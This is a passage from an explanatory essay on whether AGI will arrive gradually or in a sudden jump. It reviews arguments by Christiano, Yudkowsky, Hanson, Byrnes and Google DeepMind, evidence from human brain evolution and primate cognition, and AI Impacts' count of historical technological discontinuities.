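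These are good counterexamples to the idea that a near-copy of a winner must be nearly as valuable. They are weaker evidence about whole industries, and Yudkowsky allows that industries sometimes earn money on the way to their greatest product. He can imagine somebody selling a superhuman translator for six months before AGI arrives, but he doesn't think it would change the outcome. This is still a large concession about the prototype stage, because people would be using and paying for an early version.

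A reader of Christiano's essay suggested another way AGI could arrive suddenly. The last missing piece might be a problem that researchers are solving with an algorithm whose running time increases very rapidly with the size of the problem. A better algorithm could then make the whole system practical at once. Christiano knew of no such case with significant economic effects, and said that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff.

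### Thresholds, first entries and copies

Smooth technical progress can still produce a jump if usefulness has a threshold. Boats that improve a little every year will at some point be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical example. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres a second, and one that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to pass 500. The speed of guns would jump, but value for money would hardly change, because the much better gun would also be much more expensive.

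AI Impacts presents this as theory and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also requires manufacturers to know that the threshold exists. Companies can spend heavily on scaling LLMs because they can estimate what the next model will do, but they can't bid up the cost of an algorithm they have never heard of. The gun example therefore gives reason to doubt a jump from scaling a known method, but much less reason to doubt the discovery that Steven Byrnes expects.

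Competition with people might be another threshold, since a small improvement could turn a machine that is slightly worse than every worker, and so earns nothing, into one that takes every job. AI Impacts replies that people's skills vary widely and that how machines compare with people depends on the task. An AI would therefore overtake some people at some tasks long before it overtook everyone at every task.

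Another proposal, which AI Impacts calls "starting high", is that AGI might begin at a high level on some measure that matters. The first aeroplane didn't fly far or fast, but it was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts answers that any trait important enough to revolutionise the economy would also show up in something people already measure, such as profit. Known examples of high starts, like wingspan, tend to be unimportant.

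This shows where to look for a jump but doesn't rule one out. If AGI transformed the economy without having had a smaller effect first, profits would jump too, so AI Impacts has to rely on how rarely such measures have jumped before. It would reconsider if historical data showed that technologies that became very valuable tended to have a high value from the start.

"Deployment scaling" is the idea that the first AGI will cause a jump because its developers can copy it. AI Impacts points out that all software can be copied. A new audio player can go onto millions of machines, but on each it replaces one that was slightly worse. Copying can enlarge an existing jump but can't create one. AI Impacts adds that if human-level AGI software had appeared when the page was written, it would have been so much better than anything else computers were doing that it might have spread very fast. Byrnes's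 scenario is of this kind, so copying would make the jump he describes bigger.

### Intelligence as many small pieces

Robin Hanson argues for gradual progress from a different idea of intelligence, which he defines as being good at many mental tasks on average. He thinks people manage this because evolution gave the brain many useful modules, and most tasks use many of them. A machine with the same range would probably need thousands of good modules, and a small project couldn't improve them all. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with getting a lot of details right. He compares people who hope for one decisive invention to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

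In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes innovation in general as mostly small advances, with a few bigger ones once in a while. Yudkowsky offered the Go program AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, since it discarded everything people knew about the game and then played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one large advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one large earthquake shouldn't change estimates of the usual earthquake much, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

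Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. In most disciplines, papers' citation counts follow the same distribution once each is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI advanced in unusually big lumps, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected to find no such concentration. He acknowledged that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, which would make the distribution the same in every field regardless of how lumpy its progress was, but he thought this unlikely.

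LLMs have borne out about half of Hanson's picture. Their abilities do come from an enormous amount of content, but they absorbed it through a single training method, so nobody had to build thousands of modules one at a time. Researchers disagree about how that method has improved. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute the growing efficiency of AI algorithms largely to the accumulation of many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer. Byrnes, as described earlier, draws the opposite conclusion from the history of LLMs.

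Hanson makes an exception for copies of individual human brains. A copy that almost works may be of little use, so he allows that the first complete one might bring a sudden gain. Byrnes's method would borrow the brain's way of learning without copying anybody's brain, so Hanson's exception doesn't clearly cover it. Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace almost all workers, but he expects it to be spread across the world instead of concentrated in one project.

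### Google DeepMind's assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind safety plan, depends on gradual progress. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. This assumption still allows for sudden progress in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow so quickly that abilities shoot up within months.

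One argument for gradual progress is that when thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into improving something, the work divides into many subproblems. If the overall goal requires solving all of them, solving one leaves another as the bottleneck. If the subproblems are alternative ways to get the same gain, overall progress is the sum of many contributions. These don't all arrive at once, so the total grows more smoothly than any one of them. Researchers also take the easiest gains first, so insights that transform even a single subproblem become harder to find.

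A rival to today's methods would have to compete with far more money and trained people. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and companies had made long-term investments expecting the current approach to keep working. Shah and colleagues doubt that a new paradigm could use the existing equipment as efficiently. They also cite 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses on Coursera in 2023 as a sign of how many people are learning the skills today's methods require. Research on an unproven method is riskier and takes longer to earn a return, and a company that switched might have to write off what it had already built. However, they note that rising training costs increase the incentive to look for a cheaper method.

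The incumbent's advantages make it less likely that a new method will succeed soon, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if one did. Byrnes expects the new method to lack money and attention until it is nearly finished, so these advantages are as consistent with his account as with DeepMind's.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning may not hold after a large enough paradigm shift, which could create a new set of subproblems and a different rate of progress. They would then have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. They also acknowledge that a radically different training technique within the current paradigm could far outperform all earlier ones, though they consider this unlikely. Their examples of rival paradigms are emulations of human minds and systems that make very little use of learning. A learning algorithm taken from the cortex isn't obviously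 either, so it is unclear whether they would treat Byrnes's method as a rival paradigm or as a new technique within the current one.

The distinction matters because the safety plan relies on the assumption. Shah and colleagues intend to test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next. They prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few rounds of scaling and leave more powerful systems for later. If models are getting better at hacking, for example, developers can improve their detection of misuse in advance. Releasing models step by step also helps because users find abilities the company missed.

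The plan can handle an occasional surprise in a narrow skill, as long as no model goes from completely unable to reliably able in one step, but it can't handle the kind of jump Byrnes predicts. Shah and colleagues say that if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very probably have failed to foresee some major problem. They also think preparing for every possible jump would take too many resources.

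### One example worked both ways

A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that many small improvements led to the first nuclear bomb, but each on its own added nothing to the explosive yield. Small improvements can therefore produce a jump, depending on how they combine. This is a difficulty for DeepMind's argument too.

Suppose a job has ten steps that take an hour each, and somebody makes one of them 100 times faster. The job now takes 9.01 hours instead of 10, a saving of 9.9%. This is consistent with DeepMind's argument, since a very large advance on one subproblem has improved the whole only modestly.

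The last bottleneck is different because removing it produces a large jump in speed. If nine of the ten steps are already 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours. Speeding up the tenth step cuts that to 0.1 hours, making the job about eleven times faster. But the job was already nine times faster than at the start, so people had a very useful prototype before the jump.

Now suppose instead that a machine has ten parts and works only when all ten work. If each part fails independently of the others, the chance that the machine works is the reliability of one part multiplied by itself ten times over:

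| Reliability of each part | Chance that the whole machine works |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The engineers see steady progress from 50% to 90% to 99%, but a customer who sees only the finished machine watches it go from almost never working to working one time in three, and then nine times in ten.

For most intellectual work, the ten-step job is the better comparison, because people can do whatever steps the AI can't. AI Impacts similarly argues that computers won't suddenly improve how well cars navigate, because human drivers already use them for that. But people can't always fill the gaps. If a computer reacts very quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its reactions. Work that an AI must do alone is closer to the ten-part machine, and AGI by definition involves some work of this kind, since it has to learn new work unaided.

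An AI built by improving LLMs could gain value gradually even if it became fully independent fairly suddenly. A machine that works one time in three can also be useful if someone can easily check the result and try again.

A brain-like system might be more like the ten-part machine, if its parts do little until they are all in place. Researchers could test this by leaving parts out and seeing whether the system gets somewhat worse or stops working. They could also add the parts to LLMs one by one, but Byrnes doubts that this would help. LLM developers already know about the brain's feedback loops and its several kinds of learning, and use them where they are helpful. He thinks the missing part is the algorithm of the cortex. On his view, nine of the ten parts are already in commercial use and only the tenth is missing. A partial version of the cortex algorithm that did something useful would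 be evidence against this view, while one that stayed useless as researchers added correct pieces would support it.

### How powerful a first version must be

In the discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra summed up Christiano's view that new technologies first appear on a small scale as poor prototypes, like the Wright brothers' aircraft or GPT-1, and make a big difference only after a lot of investment.

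Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepted that the first AGI will be poor compared with later ones, but denied that this limits what it can do when it arrives. The first atomic bombs and steam engines were both crude compared with their successors, but the bombs destroyed cities while the engines pumped water, because of the physics of each device. Bensinger knows of no physical mechanism that could make first versions weak in general, since physics doesn't depend on what people find important.

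Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, answered with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. He argued that if new discoveries in a great many fields hardly ever have a large immediate effect, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. It is therefore sensible to expect the same of AI until something suggests otherwise. He assumed that one technology in twenty makes such a jump, so he started with a probability of about 5% for AI.

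Shah and Bensinger applied this reasoning to somebody in 1800 who learns that people will one day build a bomb able to level a city. Shah would give about a 5% chance that the first such bomb also destroys the Earth, and would revise that if he learned that the bomb used entirely new physics. Bensinger thinks past inventions are almost useless as a guide to such a bomb or to AGI. He says that somebody who has walked into a bookshop shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. Likewise, he thinks researchers who are building something like a new human should consider how human intelligence works and ignore the history of telescopes. Shah replied that he didn't see why the brain was a different kind of thing from an ordinary neural network, and suspected that this was close to their real disagreement.

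Bensinger is right that a base rate can't set a limit on what a new device will do. But his argument doesn't favor strong first versions either, since no law of nature requires them. If AGI is a scaled-up LLM, its predecessors already exist and do useful work, so there is little room for the first version to surprise anyone. If AGI depends on a new algorithm, the base rate is a weaker guide and the details of the algorithm matter more. Even then, Christiano's point about designers is a reason to expect a weak first version. People switch on a new kind of system as soon as it works at all, and at that point it usually works only barely.

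A process that feeds itself can be an exception. In a nuclear reactor, if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies away, and at 1.001 it grows. Yudkowsky points out that an almost-critical reactor existed only about an hour before the first critical one. In a 1959 passage that Shah and colleagues quote, the mathematician I. J. Good similarly guessed that no "mechanical brain" would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, after which very good ones would soon follow. He was wrong about at least one kind of AI, because hundreds of millions of people found LLMs useful while the models were still far from AGI. Whether a brain-like learner has a critical size is an open question.

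### Starting where LLMs stop

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes a position between the fast and incremental routes. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will never reach AGI, and asks how much would have to change.

He arranges the main discoveries behind LLMs as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, chatbots from 2022 and models that write out their reasoning from 2024. Critics such as Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually locate the wrong turn at the transformer. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. A new paradigm of that sort would be a close relative of LLMs and would inherit much of what researchers already know. (Alexander also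 uses the dates to estimate how long the wait might be.)

According to Alexander, past paradigms were valuable because they let scaling continue after an older method had stopped turning extra computing power into results efficiently. He therefore forecasts that a new paradigm will take over where LLMs stop and progress at the same rate, with only a few months of confusion in between while companies try out the proposals they already have.

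The forecast's starting point is better supported than its rate of improvement. A company choosing a replacement will compare it with its best LLM, so a method that wins narrowly would begin near the LLM's level. It need not improve at the LLM's pace afterwards. If the method needs far less computation to learn, a company that runs it in a data centre built for LLMs could far exceed the old trend. Shah and colleagues question whether the equipment would suit a new paradigm, which is a reason to expect a smaller overshoot. Greenblatt also expects early versions to work alongside LLMs and join the existing trend, but he accepts that a large paradigm shift could make the trend steeper.

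Byrnes would also dispute the starting point. His method might perform well below LLMs for years, so the companies would pass over it when reviewing their proposals.

### Existing AI as the inventor

LLMs might also find the new method themselves. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* worries about this, but adds that LLMs would presumably have to surpass human researchers first, perhaps by a significant margin. In that case, the new method could arrive very suddenly and still follow a long series of useful systems, with LLMs as the prototypes.

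Byrnes has offered an analogy that also supports gradual progress. He compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, though he calls the comparison imperfect. Greenblatt replied that if the analogy holds, the new paradigm will need a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake the best humans, and LLMs will automate a substantial share of human work before it does. That scenario is very different from one in which a small group surprises a world much like today's.

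Byrnes claims that a single AGI design could learn any job, but this leaves open whether an LLM could discover that design. His account of imitation learning implies that it would struggle, since he thinks LLMs are limited to roughly what people already know, and nobody knows the design.

That limit is harder to defend now than it was in 2025, when a commenter had already asked Byrnes whether training on automatically checked answers would let LLMs solve kinds of problems that people can't. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results that go beyond what people had worked out, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. They treat paradigm shifts and self-improving AI as separate paths from AGI to superintelligence, but expect they could happen in parallel.

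To argue that LLMs won't invent the new learning algorithm, Byrnes would now have to show that it is harder to discover than a proof or a matrix algorithm. It may well be, because a computer can check a proof line by line and time a matrix algorithm in seconds, but researchers can judge a new way of learning only by training something with it. Byrnes expects the results to look unimpressive until the method is almost complete, so an AI searching for it would have as few early signs to go on as human researchers do.

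## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about 6 million years ago, and both sides of this dispute cite what happened afterwards as evidence.

People who expect a jump argue that humans and chimpanzees differ little in biology, yet humans have built nuclear power stations and chimpanzees have not. They infer that somewhere near the human level, a small change in a brain's design must greatly increase what it can do, and that AI researchers might come across a similar change. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of their impact on the world. Steven Byrnes relies on the same comparison in *Foom & Doom 1*, noting that not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and people.

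The gradualist argument starts from the fact that evolution can't plan ahead. An animal whose half-finished brain didn't work would have died without offspring, however clever its descendants might have been. Every ancestor of modern humans therefore had a brain that worked well enough for it to survive and reproduce, so at least one route to human intelligence consists entirely of working versions.

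Both arguments could be right, since a long chain of viable animals could include one small step with huge consequences. Which argument is more informative about AI depends on what changed in the human lineage, and when.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, asked whether 86 billion is unusual for a primate brain of that size. Her laboratory turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counts the cell nuclei in it. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another turns out to be about 11 times as heavy, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is about 35 times as heavy. She worked out the primate rule without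 using any human data, and then used it to predict the human brain:

| | Predicted for a 1.5 kg rodent brain | Predicted for a 1.5 kg primate brain | Measured in humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |

The human brain's total number of neurons is within 8% of the prediction for a primate, and its cortex has fewer neurons than predicted. Judged by cell counts, the human brain is a very large but otherwise ordinary primate brain.

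The human brain also has mostly the same kinds of parts as other primate brains, according to Lancaster's (2024) review, *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*. The cortex has the same layers, with the same proportions of cell types in them. Researchers have several times proposed that a type of neuron was unique to humans, then found it in other mammals. But the differences in quantity are large. The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, and the neurons have longer and more branched extensions. Lancaster estimates that the human cortex has gained roughly 14 trillion connections as a result.

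This looks more like scaling than a new paradigm, but scaling can still have abrupt effects. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may increase exponentially with the number of neurons, and that there may be thresholds at which a brain can suddenly do much more. But by her own figures, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, just as a human has about three times as many as a gorilla, and gorillas didn't invent anything comparable to farming or writing. If tripling the number of neurons caused the human breakthrough, it did so only when the number was already high.

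If a bigger brain brings disproportionate gains, AI Impacts reasons, a bigger computer might too. But developers would then have noticed this long before AGI, and would already be using as much hardware as they could afford. The gains would be sudden only if developers suddenly became able to use more hardware, as they might if somebody discovered a new algorithm when many data centres had already been built.

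### Did brain size rise gradually?

Fossil skulls preserve the volume of the brains they held, so they can show whether brains grew steadily or in leaps. In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) compared six models of how brain size changed in hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The models included a steady trend, random drift, no change, and long stability followed by a shift. They tested these on skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old, 94 of them according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*. The steady trend fitted best by far. Growth within lineages accounted for 64% or 88% of the increase, depending on how many species one recognises. The rest came from larger-brained species appearing and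 smaller-brained ones disappearing.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar result with 285 skulls. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within species over time, and that they grew faster in more recent species. The fossils' ages, the hominins' body weights and their family tree are all uncertain, so the team ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values.

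Other researchers do see steps. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 233 fossils from 14 earlier studies and found four phases. Brain size was roughly stable from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, was stable again until about 700,000 years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, call the increase "extremely episodic and irregular". They also find that brain size increased independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, which makes the increase look less like one lucky accident.

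The disagreement is partly about timescale. Du and colleagues think their smooth trend hides bursts of selection and pauses too short to show in the fossil record, because brains grew more slowly than they would have under constant selection. But even Gingerich's steps are gradual by the standards of this debate, since the shorter of the two growth phases lasted half a million years, or 20,000 generations of 25 years each. None of these studies finds anything like a leap from an ape-sized brain to a human one.

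Fossils are much weaker evidence about what our ancestors' brains could do than about how big they were. A small change in wiring might have transformed thinking without changing skull volume, so ability could have jumped even if brain size grew smoothly.

### Genes found only in humans

Genetics better supports the claim that small changes can have large effects. According to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*, the gene ARHGAP11B, which only humans have, arose about 5 million years ago as an accidental partial copy of an older gene. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* describes what happened when researchers made it active in other species. Mice normally have a smooth cortex, but the cortex of mouse embryos developed folds within five days. Marmosets, which are small monkeys, also developed folds before birth, at a stage when their cortex is normally still smooth.

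A second group of genes, called NOTCH2NL, makes the stem cells of the developing brain divide more times before they turn into neurons. Real, Hebbar and colleagues compared these genes in 70 human and 12 ape genome sequences (*Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, 2026). Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas have partial copies of the same parent gene. These copies arose independently and don't seem to produce a stable protein, probably because they still contain four letters of DNA that the working human versions have lost. The human versions that make protein appeared between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago.

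Four letters out of three billion is about as small as a biological change can be, but an experiment on marmoset fetuses can't show whether a folded cortex would have made the animals more intelligent. The human cortex also isn't the product of a single gene. More than 20 protein-coding genes unique to humans are especially active in the cells that build it. According to *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution*, even all of them together may not be essential for most of the expansion. A chimpanzee's cortex has about 8 billion neurons, nearly five times as many as a macaque's, which has about 1.7 billion. That ratio is larger than the one between humans and chimpanzees, and it arose without any of the genes unique to humans.

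These genes also appeared millions of years before farming or writing. If one of them caused the human breakthrough, its effects took a very long time to show.

### What apes and young children can do

The argument for a jump usually assumes that the gap between people and apes lies in how well an individual can think. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this assumption in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German two-and-a-half-year-olds, who could talk but hadn't been to school. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on every task.

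Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts is larger, and using a stick as a tool. The other six were about dealing with others, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching. The scores are the share of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
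| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well with the physical world, though chimpanzees were far better with the stick. Children were much better at learning from others. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to learn everything else as they grow. They also mention the possibility that humans may specialise in understanding causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts, because children did better on the physical tasks that involved a hidden cause, like the noise.

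Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that such comparisons confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, while the apes had grown up in sanctuaries. The ages didn't overlap either, since the apes were between 3 and 21. Leavens and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which apes had to find a hidden object by following a pointing finger. The apes did worse than children on average, but the two raised by people in a human cultural setting did about as well.

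Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their apes had lived in close contact with human carers, and the children were shyer than the apes in the test. But Herrmann and colleagues also mention that dogs, which people have bred to live with them, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks of this kind and worse on physical ones. Since dogs haven't built a civilisation, doing well on these social tasks can't be enough to produce one.

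The tie on the physical tasks is also less informative than it looks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely on par with apes on these tasks. If the tasks barely separate macaques from chimpanzees, despite the difference in their brains, they could easily miss a difference between chimpanzees and children. Many of the chimpanzees were also adults, while the toddlers' minds were still developing.

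The experiment therefore leaves room for a real human advantage in individual reasoning, but it makes it harder to assume that this advantage explains the whole gap. It also favours Ryan Greenblatt in his argument with Byrnes about imitation, because children outdid apes by the widest margin on the task of learning from a demonstration.

### How knowledge piles up

On the cultural account, the decisive change was that people began to pass on what they knew reliably enough for it to accumulate. People teach their discoveries to others, who add to them, while an ape's discovery may be lost when the ape dies. AI Impacts similarly says that humans may owe their success to far better group intelligence, through innovations such as language, rather than to far better individual intelligence.

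A simple model shows why a modest change could matter so much. Suppose that a group makes ten useful discoveries in each generation and loses a fixed share of everything it knows. Its knowledge stops growing when losses equal discoveries:

stock of knowledge = discoveries per generation ÷ share lost per generation

| Share passed on to the next generation | Stock of knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|
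| 50% | 20 discoveries |
| 90% | 100 discoveries |
| 99% | 1,000 discoveries |

An improvement from 90% to 99% eventually makes the group ten times as knowledgeable, although nobody in it has become any better at discovering things. The group needs about 70 generations, or more than 1,700 years, to get halfway to its new level. In reality, knowledge also helps people make further discoveries, so growth could speed up instead of levelling off.

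The dates fit this account well. By about 500,000 years ago, some hominin skulls were already within the modern size range, but people started farming only around 12,000 years ago and first landed on the moon in 1969. Nearly all of this progress came after the last ice age, and according to Gingerich, brains have become slightly smaller since then, so brain growth can't have caused it.

Other animals also pass on knowledge. Lancaster notes that wild apes use tools and train the next generation to use them. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* reports a long-standing complaint that researchers demand proof of special learning mechanisms before they credit apes with culture, but take such mechanisms for granted in people. Few wild-ape researchers doubt that humans have far more culture, but if apes have some, the change in humans may have been one of degree.

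Biology matters as well as culture. Somebody has to make the discoveries that others copy, and even after years of training, apes can't form sentences in which one idea sits inside another. Püschel and colleagues say the acceleration they found is what one would expect if larger brains led to richer culture, which then favoured larger brains. If so, it may be impossible to say how much of the gap is due to biology and how much to culture.

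### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument differently. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he says chimpanzees are nearly useless for science or industry because evolution never selected them for usefulness. Evolution smoothly changes the qualities it selects for, but other qualities can change very quickly as a by-product. AI developers will select for usefulness from the beginning, so Christiano expects it to improve smoothly.

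AI Impacts agrees, arguing that evolution selected for the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term. It isn't clear that humans are further ahead of earlier hominins in this respect than those hominins were ahead of simpler animals. If so, somebody who selected for human-like success could probably make a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a person but somewhat worse.

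Large brains may have been a by-product. The mathematical model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains expand without direct selection for brain size, because brain size is genetically linked to the late development of egg-bearing follicles in the ovaries. This is only one model, but it weakens a natural reading of the gradualist argument. Each ancestor had to be able to survive and reproduce, but that doesn't mean each increase in brain size helped it do so by making it cleverer.

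Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look at least somewhat different when designers aim for general ability. He thinks GPT-3 was already an example of this, because it covered many subjects shallowly. But he calls Christiano's conclusion an argument from ignorance, since a different process could still be abrupt. Like Byrnes, he stresses that one brain design can do many unrelated things. Evolution produced that design by adding relatively few genes, so there must be designs in which a small addition opens up many fields at once. Yudkowsky adds that evolution's path to humans didn't pass through animals that were 95% as general as humans and had 10% of the impact.

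His claim that such designs exist is well supported, but his claim about the path goes beyond the evidence. Chimpanzees have evolved separately from humans for 6 million years, so they are cousins of humans rather than an earlier version of them. The earlier versions are extinct, so nobody can test how well *Homo erectus* would have learned to drive. Herrmann and colleagues think that social learning in *Homo erectus* was probably not yet like that of modern humans, because its brain grew in childhood more like a chimpanzee's and its groups show few cultural differences. Yet it made stone tools and spread from Africa as far as China and Java, which looks like an intermediate level of impact. If all the hominins between apes and humans were still alive, the gap that the argument starts from might look much more like a gradual increase.

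Christiano's argument also has a weakness. Developers can select for usefulness only if some early versions are more useful than others, and Byrnes doubts that this condition holds.

### From evolution to engineering

Even if the brain evolved entirely gradually, that wouldn't show that people have to invent AGI gradually. Evolution can only modify what already exists, which is why important human genes began as damaged copies of older ones. Engineers can abandon an old design and start again, copy a finished design without building its predecessors, and use a theory to predict that a machine will work before any version of it does.

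AI researchers can also keep a design that doesn't work for longer than natural selection can. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to Striedter, Avise and Ayala's *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). An animal with a larger brain had to find the extra food from the start, so a larger brain could not have evolved if it only became useful after a thousand generations. A laboratory can pay for a useless machine for ten years if its backers believe in the theory.

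Engineers may also be able to do in one step what evolution did slowly. Brain size in the human line roughly tripled over about 3 million years, while GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The comparison is rough, because parameters aren't neurons. But if humans are mainly scaled-up apes, a team that had built something like a chimpanzee's brain might build something like a human one in its next training run. The gradual change in the fossil record would then be a poor guide to the speed of the last stage of AI development.

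The animals that came before humans are a problem for the idea that there would be no useful prototypes. If the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, monkeys and apes presumably run a learning algorithm very similar to the one Byrnes attributes to the human cortex. They can't write emails, but they can climb, handle unfamiliar objects and find their way around, and a robotics company would pay a great deal for software with those abilities. Byrnes could answer that animals owe much of this to instincts and older parts of the brain, which a copy of the cortex would lack. The usefulness of an early version would then depend on how many of those other parts its developers had also reproduced.

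The long delay between modern-sized brains and modern technology need not happen again either. Early humans had little recorded knowledge to learn from and had to build it up themselves. A machine that learned as well as they did could start with the contents of the world's libraries, so its achievements might catch up with its abilities within months. However, LLMs already learn from those libraries. If the great change in human history was gaining access to what others had discovered, existing AI systems have already made much of that change. A new method would need some other advantage to leap ahead of them, most obviously the ability to add to that knowledge much faster than people or LLMs can.

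## How often other technologies have jumped

The history of technology is a closer comparison for AI than evolution is, because engineers don't have to work the way evolution does. A sudden AGI would not be unusual if new machines have often arrived far ahead of the trend, but if these jumps are rare, people who expect one in AI need a special reason. AI Impacts, which measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, spent several years counting such jumps.

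### How the search worked

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the temperatures at which superconductors work. According to the project's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. Then they looked for measures that people cared about and that had usable data.

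AI Impacts measured the jump in a new record by calculating how many years the gain would have taken at the previous rate, then subtracting the years since the last record. Suppose a record set five years ago stood at 600, the trend had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of ten years or more and called those of a hundred or more large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to stand out clearly.

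Because of the subtraction, if a field stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once, that doesn't count as a jump. If LLMs stalled for ten years and a brain-modelled method then delivered what people had expected by that date, that wouldn't count either, even though it would feel like a jump.

### The ten large jumps

The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 of the large ones were also robust, and ten events produced them all:

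| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
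| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

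Some famous inventions are not among the jumps. Penicillin produced no jump in US deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, expects the data to contain many small errors but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events. The sizes of the jumps are less certain. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth was accelerating towards a limit, as the naval data suggest.

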